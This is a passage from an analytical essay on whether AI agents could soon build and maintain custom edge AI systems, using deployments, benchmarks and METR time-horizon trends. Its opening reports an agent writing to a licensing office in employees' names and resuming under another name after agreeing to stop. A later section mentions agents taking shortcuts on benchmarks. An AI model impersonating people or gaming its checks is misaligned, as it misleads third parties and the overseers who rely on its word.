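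Identity checks can therefore raise an agent's costs even when they don't stop it. Mona also tried to get around its lack of standing by writing to the alcohol licensing office in the names of Andon Labs employees. When someone objected, it agreed to stop, but then did it again under another employee's name. A company that lets an agent apply for permits may be held responsible for letters its employees didn't write.

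To get an outdoor seating permit, the agent sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police returned it for revision, and the agent eventually got the permit. An agent installing an outdoor camera would also have to plan for a place it hasn't seen. To choose a pole, it has to know what view the camera would have from there, where the power comes from and whether a tree will block the view in summer. Photographs and maps can provide some of this information, but someone may still have to visit the site.

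### Finding and directing people

Agents can recruit workers through ordinary job sites. Fortune reports that agents at Andon Labs' businesses posted advertisements, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay, so the agents have directed staff but could not employ anyone themselves.

AI agents have supervised people less well. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and it excused 27 late arrivals. One employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

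Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy itself but applied it only after a member of staff asked it to look, *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) reports. Similarly, an agent that manages devices may set a sensible limit for missed alarms but not check whether the cameras exceed it, unless ordinary software runs the check on a schedule.

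For a single job, such as mounting a camera, an agent needs a contractor rather than an employee. RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026, offers people whom agents can hire by the task, but there is little sign that agents use it much. In February, when the site was at most two months old, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active listings, while the homepage advertised 12,049, which the paper explains as the number of places for workers across all past listings. A researcher who downloaded the site's data that month found no completed bookings, according to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), the software company Artificial Studio's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit.

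By the end of May, the site had more listings, but people had posted most of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman. The sites labeled 676 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, which used just 20 account names. Nearly half of the tasks required physical action. More than half of the listings (404) had already been cancelled, and the study doesn't show how many of the others led to finished work.

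Many requesters also wanted proof, and they asked for a photograph in 37% of the tasks. Checking the work should be easier for an edge device than for most errands. A newly mounted camera can send the agent a picture of its own view, which shows whether it points the right way, although the agent can't tell from the picture whether the screws will hold in a storm.

### Designing a circuit board

Many projects can use a board from a shop, but others need a new one. The elk camera's researchers designed their own. Software can now do much of the layout, deciding where each part goes and how copper tracks connect the parts.

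The best-known example comes from Quilter, a start-up that sells software for laying out circuit boards. In December 2025, it presented a working Linux computer with 843 parts on two boards. Quilter says that people spent 38.5 hours on the layout and that professional designers had estimated it would take 428. The software started from a finished circuit diagram, and engineers set the rules for the layout and cleaned up the result.

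Even if the figures are right, 38.5 hours of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $3,850, about 130 times as much as training the small language model from the last section. A camera board would be much simpler than a computer and should take less time. Factories accept board designs online and can fit the parts, so an agent with a budget could order finished boards. Somebody would still have to test the first one and, if it didn't work, find out why.

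### Keeping the model accurate

A model's test score applies only to data like the test data. An elk classifier that learned from summer pictures may mistake a snow-covered bush for an animal. Long shadows from the low winter sun, dirt on the lens, or a replacement camera that records colours differently can also change the images. The program still runs as before, but the network's weights fit the new images less well.

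A drop in accuracy that sounds small can have a large effect. If the elk camera in the earlier example took its 1,000 pictures in a day and winter lowered its accuracy from 96.7% to 90%, false alarms would rise from about 33 to 99, and the camera would miss one of the ten elk pictures.

The farmer would notice the false alarms but not the missed elk, because the camera discards those pictures to save data, which is how edge systems keep running costs low. The camera would have to send a random sample of its discarded pictures for anyone to find these errors. If it sent ten a day out of about 890, a missed elk would appear in the sample roughly once every three months, by which time winter would be over.

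Operators therefore watch simpler signals as well, such as the average brightness of the pictures, the number of alerts, the battery voltage and the time since a device last reported. An agent can compare these across hundreds of devices and flag the unusual ones. The signals show that something has changed, but not whether the model is wrong. If alerts double, snow may be causing false alerts, or there may be twice as many elk.

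Once the agent has found a problem, it needs new pictures with correct labels. A large language model that can read images could label many of them, saving human work, but the small model would then learn the large one's mistakes. Retraining costs only a few dollars. The agent should test the new model on old summer pictures as well as new winter ones, since a network trained only on snowy pictures can get worse at recognising elk in grass.

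No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an agent maintain real edge AI devices for weeks by monitoring their accuracy, retraining their models and sending out updates. *AutoVend* (2026) comes closest to the planning involved. In this simulation, based on real sales records, one agent manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories and homes. Each restocking visit costs money, so the agent has to decide when one is worthwhile. An agent maintaining a fleet of cameras would face the same decision, but a camera's model can fail without any obvious sign, unlike a vending machine that runs out of goods.

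### When an update fails

A failed update can cost far more than training the model. If it disables a device, the cost is roughly:

cost of a failed update = number of devices × share disabled × cost per visit

Suppose an agent updates 1,000 cameras at once, and repairing each one takes a $200 site visit. A fault that disables all of them would cost $200,000. Updating ten cameras first would limit the loss to $2,000, but a small trial can miss a fault that affects only some devices, such as those with an older sensor. If the fault affects 10% of the cameras, a trial of ten has a 65% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9^10). If the trial misses it, the full update disables about 100 cameras and costs $20,000. Choosing trial cameras of every age and type improves the odds, provided the agent has an accurate list of what is installed.

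Returning automatically to the old version helps only if the device can detect that the new one has failed. If a new version left a camera's radio off at its update times, the camera could not receive further updates, as happened to the boards without a startup delay in Embedded Arena. It would keep taking pictures and pass its own check, so the owner would discover the fault only when the next update failed to arrive. Someone can drive out to a farm and reset a camera, but nobody can reset a satellite by hand, so it needs a basic program that no update can overwrite.

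## For which tasks would a custom system be possible and worth building?

Clark expects agents to build small AI systems for "arbitrary purposes". Taken literally, that includes tasks for which nobody has any data and tasks in which one mistake is a disaster. An agent can build a useful system by itself only if the task meets four conditions:

- Labelled data exist, or the agent can get somebody or something to make them.
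- A program can score the result, so that the agent knows whether a change helped.
- The model that the task needs fits the device.
- The owner can tolerate the errors that remain.

The last two are hard to meet together, because fewer errors usually require a larger network. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses image classifiers trained in 80 set-ups to estimate how much of a worker's time on a visual task each size of model could save. For a task with two possible answers, such as damaged or intact, a network with 250,000 parameters and 25,000 training pictures would save 80% of the time. Saving 91% would take 5 million parameters, four times as many pictures and five times as many training steps. At 8 bits per parameter, the small network's weights would fit on the MAX78000, but the large network's weights would not fit even on the STM32N6.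 With 500 possible answers, the small network would save only 35% of the time.

Most visual tasks at work are closer to the easy end. Li and colleagues had experts examine 461 of them, and the experts found that most have fewer than ten possible answers.

### Counting vehicles

Bengaluru has more than 5,000 safety cameras. In the prototype Clark describes, a detector on a Jetson board classifies each vehicle it finds, and other software tracks the vehicle from frame to frame to avoid counting it more than once.

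The task meets all four conditions. A person can count the vehicles in a few recordings, and an agent can then score its system against those counts and improve it. Sharma, Naman and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge–Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* that the smaller of their Jetson boards handles about 200 frames a second, enough for eight cameras at 25 frames a second each. A traffic forecast is still useful if the detector misses a few motorcycles, although a system that issued fines would need to be far more accurate.

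Labeling the pictures was the expensive part. General photograph collections such as COCO contain plenty of cars but don't represent auto-rickshaws well. The researchers had people label local pictures, and detectors trained on these scored 8.4% to 31.5% better than the same detectors trained on COCO. Repeating that work in every city would cost too much, so they used a large model to produce new labels.

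### When a large model labels data for a small one

SAM3, a large image model from Meta, finds objects that match a written description such as "a sedan". On the Jetson boards, it takes 4.0 to 6.3 seconds to process a picture, and in that time one camera records 100 to 158 new ones. That is much too slow to count live traffic, but SAM3 can label a sample of pictures for training the small detector. At 6.3 seconds each, labeling 1,260 pictures takes about 2.2 hours.

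*TrafficFab* (Arya, Naman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that gives SAM3 only the difficult cases. The small detector assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to each vehicle it reports. The system discards reports below about 0.4 as noise and keeps the small detector's label for those above about 0.7. SAM3 relabels the vehicles in between, choosing from 13 types, and the system accepts its answer only if SAM3's confidence also exceeds about 0.7.

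This cut-off removes doubtful labels but keeps wrong labels that the detector is confident about. If the small detector is 0.9 sure that a cargo three-wheeler is a car, SAM3 never receives the picture, and the wrong label goes into the training data. SAM3 also doesn't receive the picture if a vehicle is so unfamiliar that the detector gives it a confidence of 0.2.

The harm from SAM3's mistakes depends on their pattern. If it mislabels a random 10% of auto-rickshaws, the small detector still gets nine correct labels for every wrong one and can learn to identify them correctly. If SAM3 instead mislabels every auto-rickshaw with a cargo box, the small detector gets no correct examples of that kind and learns the mistake.

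If SAM3 also labelled the test pictures, the problem would be hidden, because a detector that copied the mistake would be scored as correct. A person should therefore label some test pictures independently. This takes little work, since 400 pictures are enough to measure an accuracy of 90% with a margin of error of about three percentage points (2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400)).

### A pump that has never failed

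A worn bearing in a water pump often sounds different before it fails, and a neural network small enough to fit on a microcontroller can detect the change. Even if nobody has recorded this type of pump failing, an agent could use anomaly detection, which means training the network on the sound of healthy pumps and having it raise an alarm when the sound changes.

An agent with only healthy recordings can't score its network properly. It can measure how often the network raises a false alarm but not how often it would miss a failure, so a network that never raises an alarm would score perfectly. Agents took shortcuts in Embedded Arena, and one told to minimise false alarms might build a network that never raises any alarm.

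Physics can supply some of the missing data. Whenever a ball rolls over a damaged spot on the bearing's fixed outer ring, it makes a click. For a simple ball bearing, a textbook formula gives the rate:

clicks per second = (number of balls / 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter / pitch diameter)

The pitch diameter is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. With nine balls, 25 turns per second and a ball diameter one fifth of the pitch diameter, the bearing makes 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90 clicks per second. An agent could add such clicks to healthy recordings and check whether the network detects them.

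A real bearing may also fail from rust or lack of grease, which sound different. Testing for those faults would require somebody to ruin a few bearings on purpose and record them. Without such recordings, the system can report only that a pump sounds unusual, and a mechanic has to find out why. These reports are useful alongside regular inspections, but it would be reckless to cancel them because no alarm had sounded.

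### Screening for a disease

Suppose an agent builds a phone app that uses a neural network to look for a disease in photographs of the eye. The network would fit on a phone, and hospitals have many photographs. But the photographs need labels, either from specialists or from later examinations that confirm the diagnosis, and patients' records are confidential. A program can score the network against these labels, though a network that scores well at one hospital may do worse at another with different cameras and patients.

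Errors are the main obstacle. If 50 people in 10,000 have the disease and the network correctly classifies 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, it misses two or three ill people and flags about 498 healthy people for further tests. Each of them needs an appointment, whereas a farmer can dismiss a false elk alert at a glance.

Higher accuracy is expensive. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, used a formula for the amount of labelled data that a vision system needs. With the task held fixed, it comes down to:

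examples needed ∝ (share of errors)^(−1/0.12)

Halving the errors therefore takes about 320 times as many examples (2^8.33). The formula was fitted to many tasks and could be far off for any one of them, but where labels are this scarce, cheap training runs don't help much.

A system that leaves difficult cases to doctors can be less accurate. In Li and colleagues' cost model, such partial automation is often cheapest, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. An agent might build such a system, but people would still have to run the clinical study to test whether it is safe.

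### Clark's case for an economic boom

Clark argues that agents would use custom edge systems to give themselves better sensors and actuators (the motors, valves and switches through which software acts on the world). The agents would then know more about the physical world and act on it more effectively. He considers this one of the main ways AI could cause a "sudden exponential boom" in economic activity.

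He doesn't explain why the growth would be exponential. Presumably the gains would pay for more devices. If every dollar spent on devices returned $1.20 within a year and the owners reinvested all of it, spending would double roughly every four years. If the best sites already had sensors and the next dollar returned only 90 cents, the growth would stop.

Research on the cost of automation gives the argument some support. Svanberg and colleagues describe a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Li and colleagues estimate that, for US firms acting alone, only 10.8% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay, would be worth automating. If all the firms in an industry group shared one system and its development cost, the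 figure would be 96.7%.

An agent that made development very cheap could have a similar effect without any sharing. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by some of the 2024 study's researchers, predicts that automation will slow after a first phase, until AI costs fall a lot or new business models appear. Agents might cause that fall in costs.

The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, and in 2024 Svanberg and colleagues put the share for single firms at 23% instead of 10.8%. Even if the whole US economy shared its vision systems, the work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all pay. But that estimate counts only work that employers already pay people to do. It leaves out the elk camera, because hardly any farmer would pay someone to watch 7,500 acres for elk day and night. Clark's boom would have to come largely from new uses like that one.

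### Is a custom model necessary?

For many tasks, an agent wouldn't need to train anything. Ready-made detectors recognise people, cars and dogs, and a large model can answer questions about almost any picture. Li and colleagues accept that off-the-shelf models are good enough for some tasks, but think that many others need extra training on task-specific data. The results from Bengaluru support this view, at least for objects that are uncommon elsewhere.

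Calling a large model makes the most sense for rare events. At an assumed tenth of a cent per picture, a camera that sent ten pictures a day would cost 30 cents a month. One picture a minute would cost $43 a month, and 25 a second would cost about $65,000. A model on the device avoids these charges and also works without a connection.

Small general models will probably keep improving, so fewer tasks would need custom training. Someone would still have to fit the general model to the chip, and an agent could do part of that work too.

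### How many devices justify a custom design?

Engineering may also be such a small part of the total cost that cheaper engineering changes little. Whether it is depends on the number of devices. Svanberg and colleagues call the point at which a vision system becomes as cheap as human labour its "minimum viable scale". A similar calculation works for the choice between a custom model on the device and a plain camera that sends its pictures to the cloud:

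cost per custom camera = design cost / number of cameras + device + installation + upkeep

smallest worthwhile number = design cost / (cost per cloud camera − cost per custom camera without design)

The figures below are assumptions for a small outdoor camera over three years, ignoring interest.

| Cost per camera | Custom model on the device | Pictures sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Device | $150 | $60 |
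| Installation | $200 | $200 |
| Upkeep | $180 | $120 |
| Sending and analysing pictures | $0 | $432 |
| Total without design | $530 | $812 |

The $432 is $12 a month, with $10 for mobile data, as the elk farmer paid, and $2 for analysis. Upkeep costs more for the custom camera because somebody has to check and retrain its model. The custom camera sends its few alerts over its own long-range radio, which is free to use.

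Each custom camera saves $282. Four weeks of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $16,000. The example assumes that using the agent costs $460, with $60 for compute and fees and $400 for four hours of an expert's supervision. The next table gives the smallest number of cameras whose savings would cover the cost of each design.

| | Expert's design | Agent's design |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data are free | 57 | 2 |
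| Labelling costs $5,000 | 75 | 20 |
| Labelling costs $5,000 and the cloud $5 a month | 700 | 182 |

When labels are free, the agent lowers the threshold from 57 cameras to two. If someone has to pay for labelling, it takes up most of the agent's design budget, and the threshold falls much less. If the cloud cost less than $4.17 a month, the custom camera would never pay off, however cheap its design, because the extra cost of the device and its upkeep would exceed the saving.

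The objection therefore holds for large fleets. With 1,000 cameras and free labels, the expert's design accounts for 3% of the $546,000 total, so an agent could save very little. With ten cameras, the expert's design costs $1,600 per camera, three times as much as everything else combined, and the agent reduces that to $46 per camera. Agents would make the most difference for tasks that need only a few devices, and a world of small AI systems for arbitrary purposes would include many such tasks.

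### Does cheaper building lead to more use?

People may not want many more systems, even cheap ones. The best evidence so far comes from software, where agents already do much of the building. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

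Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code before its release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. As a simple illustration, suppose that agents' work *A* and people's work *H* matter equally and both start at 1:

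output = ((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and even an infinite *A* raises it by only 26%. The elasticity for edge devices may be different, but if people keep mounting cameras and labelling pictures at the same pace, output will have a similar limit even if agents design systems instantly.

Use has grown even less than output. Demirer and colleagues also studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

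A farmer who orders a custom camera for his own fields doesn't need it to attract other users. The camera is more like software that companies build for themselves, which Demirer and colleagues don't cover. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Of these, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Companies seem to want custom software when it is cheap enough.

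The survey offers less support for a boom. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, and among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%. The share reporting a significant effect of at least 5% of profit also stayed at about 6%, which suggests that gains didn't grow much at companies that already had some. Many large companies had begun scaling up agents within the past year, so some of the effect on profit may not have appeared yet. Only 3% of respondents reported scaling up agents in manufacturing, where custom sensors might be especially useful, although many of the companies surveyed don't manufacture anything.

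## Could agents run the whole process reliably within a few years?

Most of the agents described so far did one part of a project, while people prepared the inputs and checked the results. Clark predicts that agents will do all the parts in sequence. This is harder than doing each part well, because one bad step can ruin the steps that follow.

### How errors add up

Suppose a project has six steps. The agent settles the goal, gets labelled data, rents compute, trains the model, fits it to the chip and has it installed. If each step succeeds with the same chance *p*, independently of the others, then:

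chance that the project succeeds = p^6

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 53% of its projects. At 98% per step, it completes 89%. If the agent gets three tries at each step, the formula used for RepliBench's ten attempts raises a 90% success rate per step to 1 − 0.1^3, or 99.9%.

| Chance per step | Whole project, one try per step | Whole project, up to two retries per step |
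|---|---|---|
| 67% | 9% | 80% |
| 90% | 53% | 99% |
| 98% | 89% | more than 99.9% |

The first row is plausible. Agents fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. But each attempt covers a whole task, and a single step of a project may be easier.

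The right-hand column assumes that every retry has an independent chance of success, which is often untrue. The non-profit METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

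If GPT-5 had an even chance on the mixed tasks, it would complete half of all the tasks in one try. Two retries would raise that to only 63%, because retries don't help with the third of tasks that always fail. If every try at every task had an independent 50% chance, two retries would raise it to 88%. The agents in Embedded Arena that misread a missed deadline got stuck in the same way. A different language model or a person might have gotten them unstuck.

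### Failures without an error message

Retries also require the agent to notice that it has failed. It can notice and try again when a compiler prints an error, a board doesn't boot, a rental company declines a payment, or a device rejects a file without a valid signature.

Poor labels produce no such signal, and the test score stays high if the test pictures are mislabelled in the same way. A wrong goal is even harder to notice. If a farmer needs a warning before elk reach his crops and the agent builds a camera that recognises elk only at close range, the camera can pass every test and still warn him too late.

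Suppose retries raise the success rate of four of the six steps to 99.9% but leave the goal and the labels at 90% each. The project then succeeds 81% of the time (0.9^2 × 0.999^4). If a person checks just those two steps and raises each to 98%, the project succeeds 96% of the time. A few hours of human attention therefore help far more on the goal and the labels than on compiling the code.

AI companies have the same trouble in their own research. OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports.

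### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how much work an agent can do without help. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR uses the results to fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length.

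Task length here means how long a task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The agent is usually several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes.

The curve has this form:

p / (1 − p) = (50% horizon / task length)^b

The left side is the odds of success, and *b* sets how quickly they fall as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, *b* would be 1, and the odds would be 16 hours divided by the length of the task. An 80-hour job would then have odds of 0.2, or a 17% chance of success. For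 a 98% chance, the task could take a person no more than 20 minutes.

That last number is only a calculation. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them. But it expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%.

Even the published values are uncertain for the best agents. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contain few very long tasks, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. In the version of the tests that METR (2026) released in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours,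 and the other lengths were estimates.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

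In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. An agent building a camera to detect damaged parcels would also have to design its own test. Testing a parcel detector is much easier than testing a frontier model, so the result doesn't show that an agent would fail. But it does suggest that agents are weakest at designing tests, the step where mistakes are hardest to notice.

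### An extrapolation

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until agents can do a longer job is:

months = doubling time × log2(length of the job / present horizon)

At a guess, a small edge project would require 80 hours of work at a computer, or two working weeks. Assuming an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, somewhat below Naam's figure, the horizon would have to grow about 26-fold to reach 80 hours, which takes 4.7 doublings.

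*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would reach 80-hour tasks in 33 months, in early 2029. More recent models have improved faster, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, and four months according to Newsroom America. If the length doubles every four months, agents would reach 80-hour tasks in 19 months, in December 2027. Clark's date of around spring 2028 falls between these two dates.

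Another measure supports the faster rate. Naam reports that a rise of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to TechRadar, Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI has measured a rise of 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index since August 2025. At these rates, the horizon would double every 4.3 months and every 3.7 months, respectively. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested.

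The result depends on the assumptions as much as on the trend:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Reached if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Reached if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-hour job, 80% success, starting at 3.1 hours | 4.7 | December 2027 | Early 2029 |
| The same, starting at 4 hours | 4.3 | October 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 160-hour job, starting at 3.1 hours | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
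| 80-hour job, 98% success, starting at 20 minutes | 7.9 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |

The third row assumes four weeks of work, as long as the expert's design took in the camera example. Twice as much work adds only one more doubling, while requiring 98% reliability instead of 80% adds about three. An owner who wants to leave the agent unsupervised would probably require the higher figure.

All four rows also rest on the assumption that building an edge system resembles METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR gives reasons to doubt this. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also found that time horizons in other fields followed similar exponential trends but at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all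 economically valuable work.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies' records show how agents perform on tasks that weren't designed as tests. In a November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks.

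These are large gains in seven months. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete about 93% of the tasks in both groups by April 2028. A project with six steps at 93% each would still have only a 65% chance of being finished without retries. The trend may also overstate the agents' improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the gain could come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents.

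Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. They would probably do better on a network like TinyIceNet, because OpenAI's training runs and software are far more complicated than a three-hour run on a desktop graphics card. The ranking is still useful, because an edge project consists largely of the two kinds of work agents did worst at and involves little monitoring.

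OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. The agents therefore work much as they would under the weak reading of Clark's prediction, except that a researcher is close by when they get stuck.

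Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. After adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. A horizon estimated from the capabilities index would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

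A rough check supports his figure for OpenAI. If the success rate is 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the midpoints of the two time ranges on a logarithmic scale), a curve like METR's through both points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, since the check uses only two points and no adjustment, but the answer is clearly minutes rather than hours.

Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to an 80-hour job takes 8.2 doublings. That would take until the summer of 2029 with a doubling every four months, or until the summer of 2031 with one every seven. Naam thinks the faster rate is too optimistic for real work, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

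This comparison is too harsh, though, because METR's hours and OpenAI's hours differ. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. An 80-hour job in METR's terms might then take an OpenAI researcher eight hours. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which makes the projected date earlier, either mid-2028 or the summer of 2029. OpenAI's hours are also estimates, and in the September report an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded.

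The main outside evidence on Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but considers that share very uncertain.

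Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, staff who used the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

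Anthropic's researchers told METR that their research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through contributions that AI makes entirely on its own. METR sees signs that such independent contributions will soon matter more. A company can double its pace with assistants that need frequent correction, but an agent that builds and installs edge systems alone has nobody to correct it.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to Infobae, those who worked on the first training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one reported that his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Most edge projects don't need new ideas of this kind (TinyIceNet, for example, adapted a well-known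 design), so agents may be ready for such work well before they can do original research.

### Work that better models don't speed up

Agents improve fastest on tasks where a computer can measure the result within minutes or hours. PostTrainBench and Embedded Arena both give a score after every attempt. Scores on PostTrainBench rose quickly, and in Embedded Arena an agent beat an expert at work that usually takes weeks.

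Ordering parts and running a field trial take about as long for an agent as for a person. Suppose a camera project takes four weeks of computer work, two weeks of waiting for parts and ten weeks of outdoor trials. An agent that did the computer work instantly would shorten the project from 16 weeks to 12. If the trial failed and the camera needed new hardware, the next round would take another 12 weeks. There is time for six such rounds between late November 2026 and the end of April 2028. A camera that has to work in snow could be tested in only two winters.

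An agent can wait out these delays, and it can run a hundred projects at once. But it has to keep track of each one for months, and the agent in charge of the Stockholm café lost track of its orders within weeks. Delays also make mistakes take longer to fix, so choosing the wrong lens sets a project back by months rather than an hour.

Slow results may also slow the improvement of the models themselves. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A developer can have a model write a million programs and run them overnight, but can't collect a million results from cameras left outdoors for ten weeks. Simulations could supply some of the practice. Agents may therefore improve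 more slowly at choosing a site or planning maintenance than at shrinking a network.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Clark's "couple of years" appeared in an issue of his newsletter that opened with Cotra's revised forecast. In January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months would require the horizon to double every 3.3 months, faster than either rate used above.

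Some recent forecasts are faster still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. AI systems would then develop their successors without human help. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

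Naam expects slow progress, and he gives a rate rather than a date. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both claims can be true, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, but METR and the economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

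The two sides draw opposite conclusions from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz considers progress several months ahead of it, while Naam finds that it overestimates the length of real tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100. But they measure different things, since Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up research and Naam looks at how long a task an agent can finish without help. An assistant that often fails can still save its user a lot of time, so research may go faster long before agents can work alone. Naam's measure is more relevant to whether agents could build an edge system without people.

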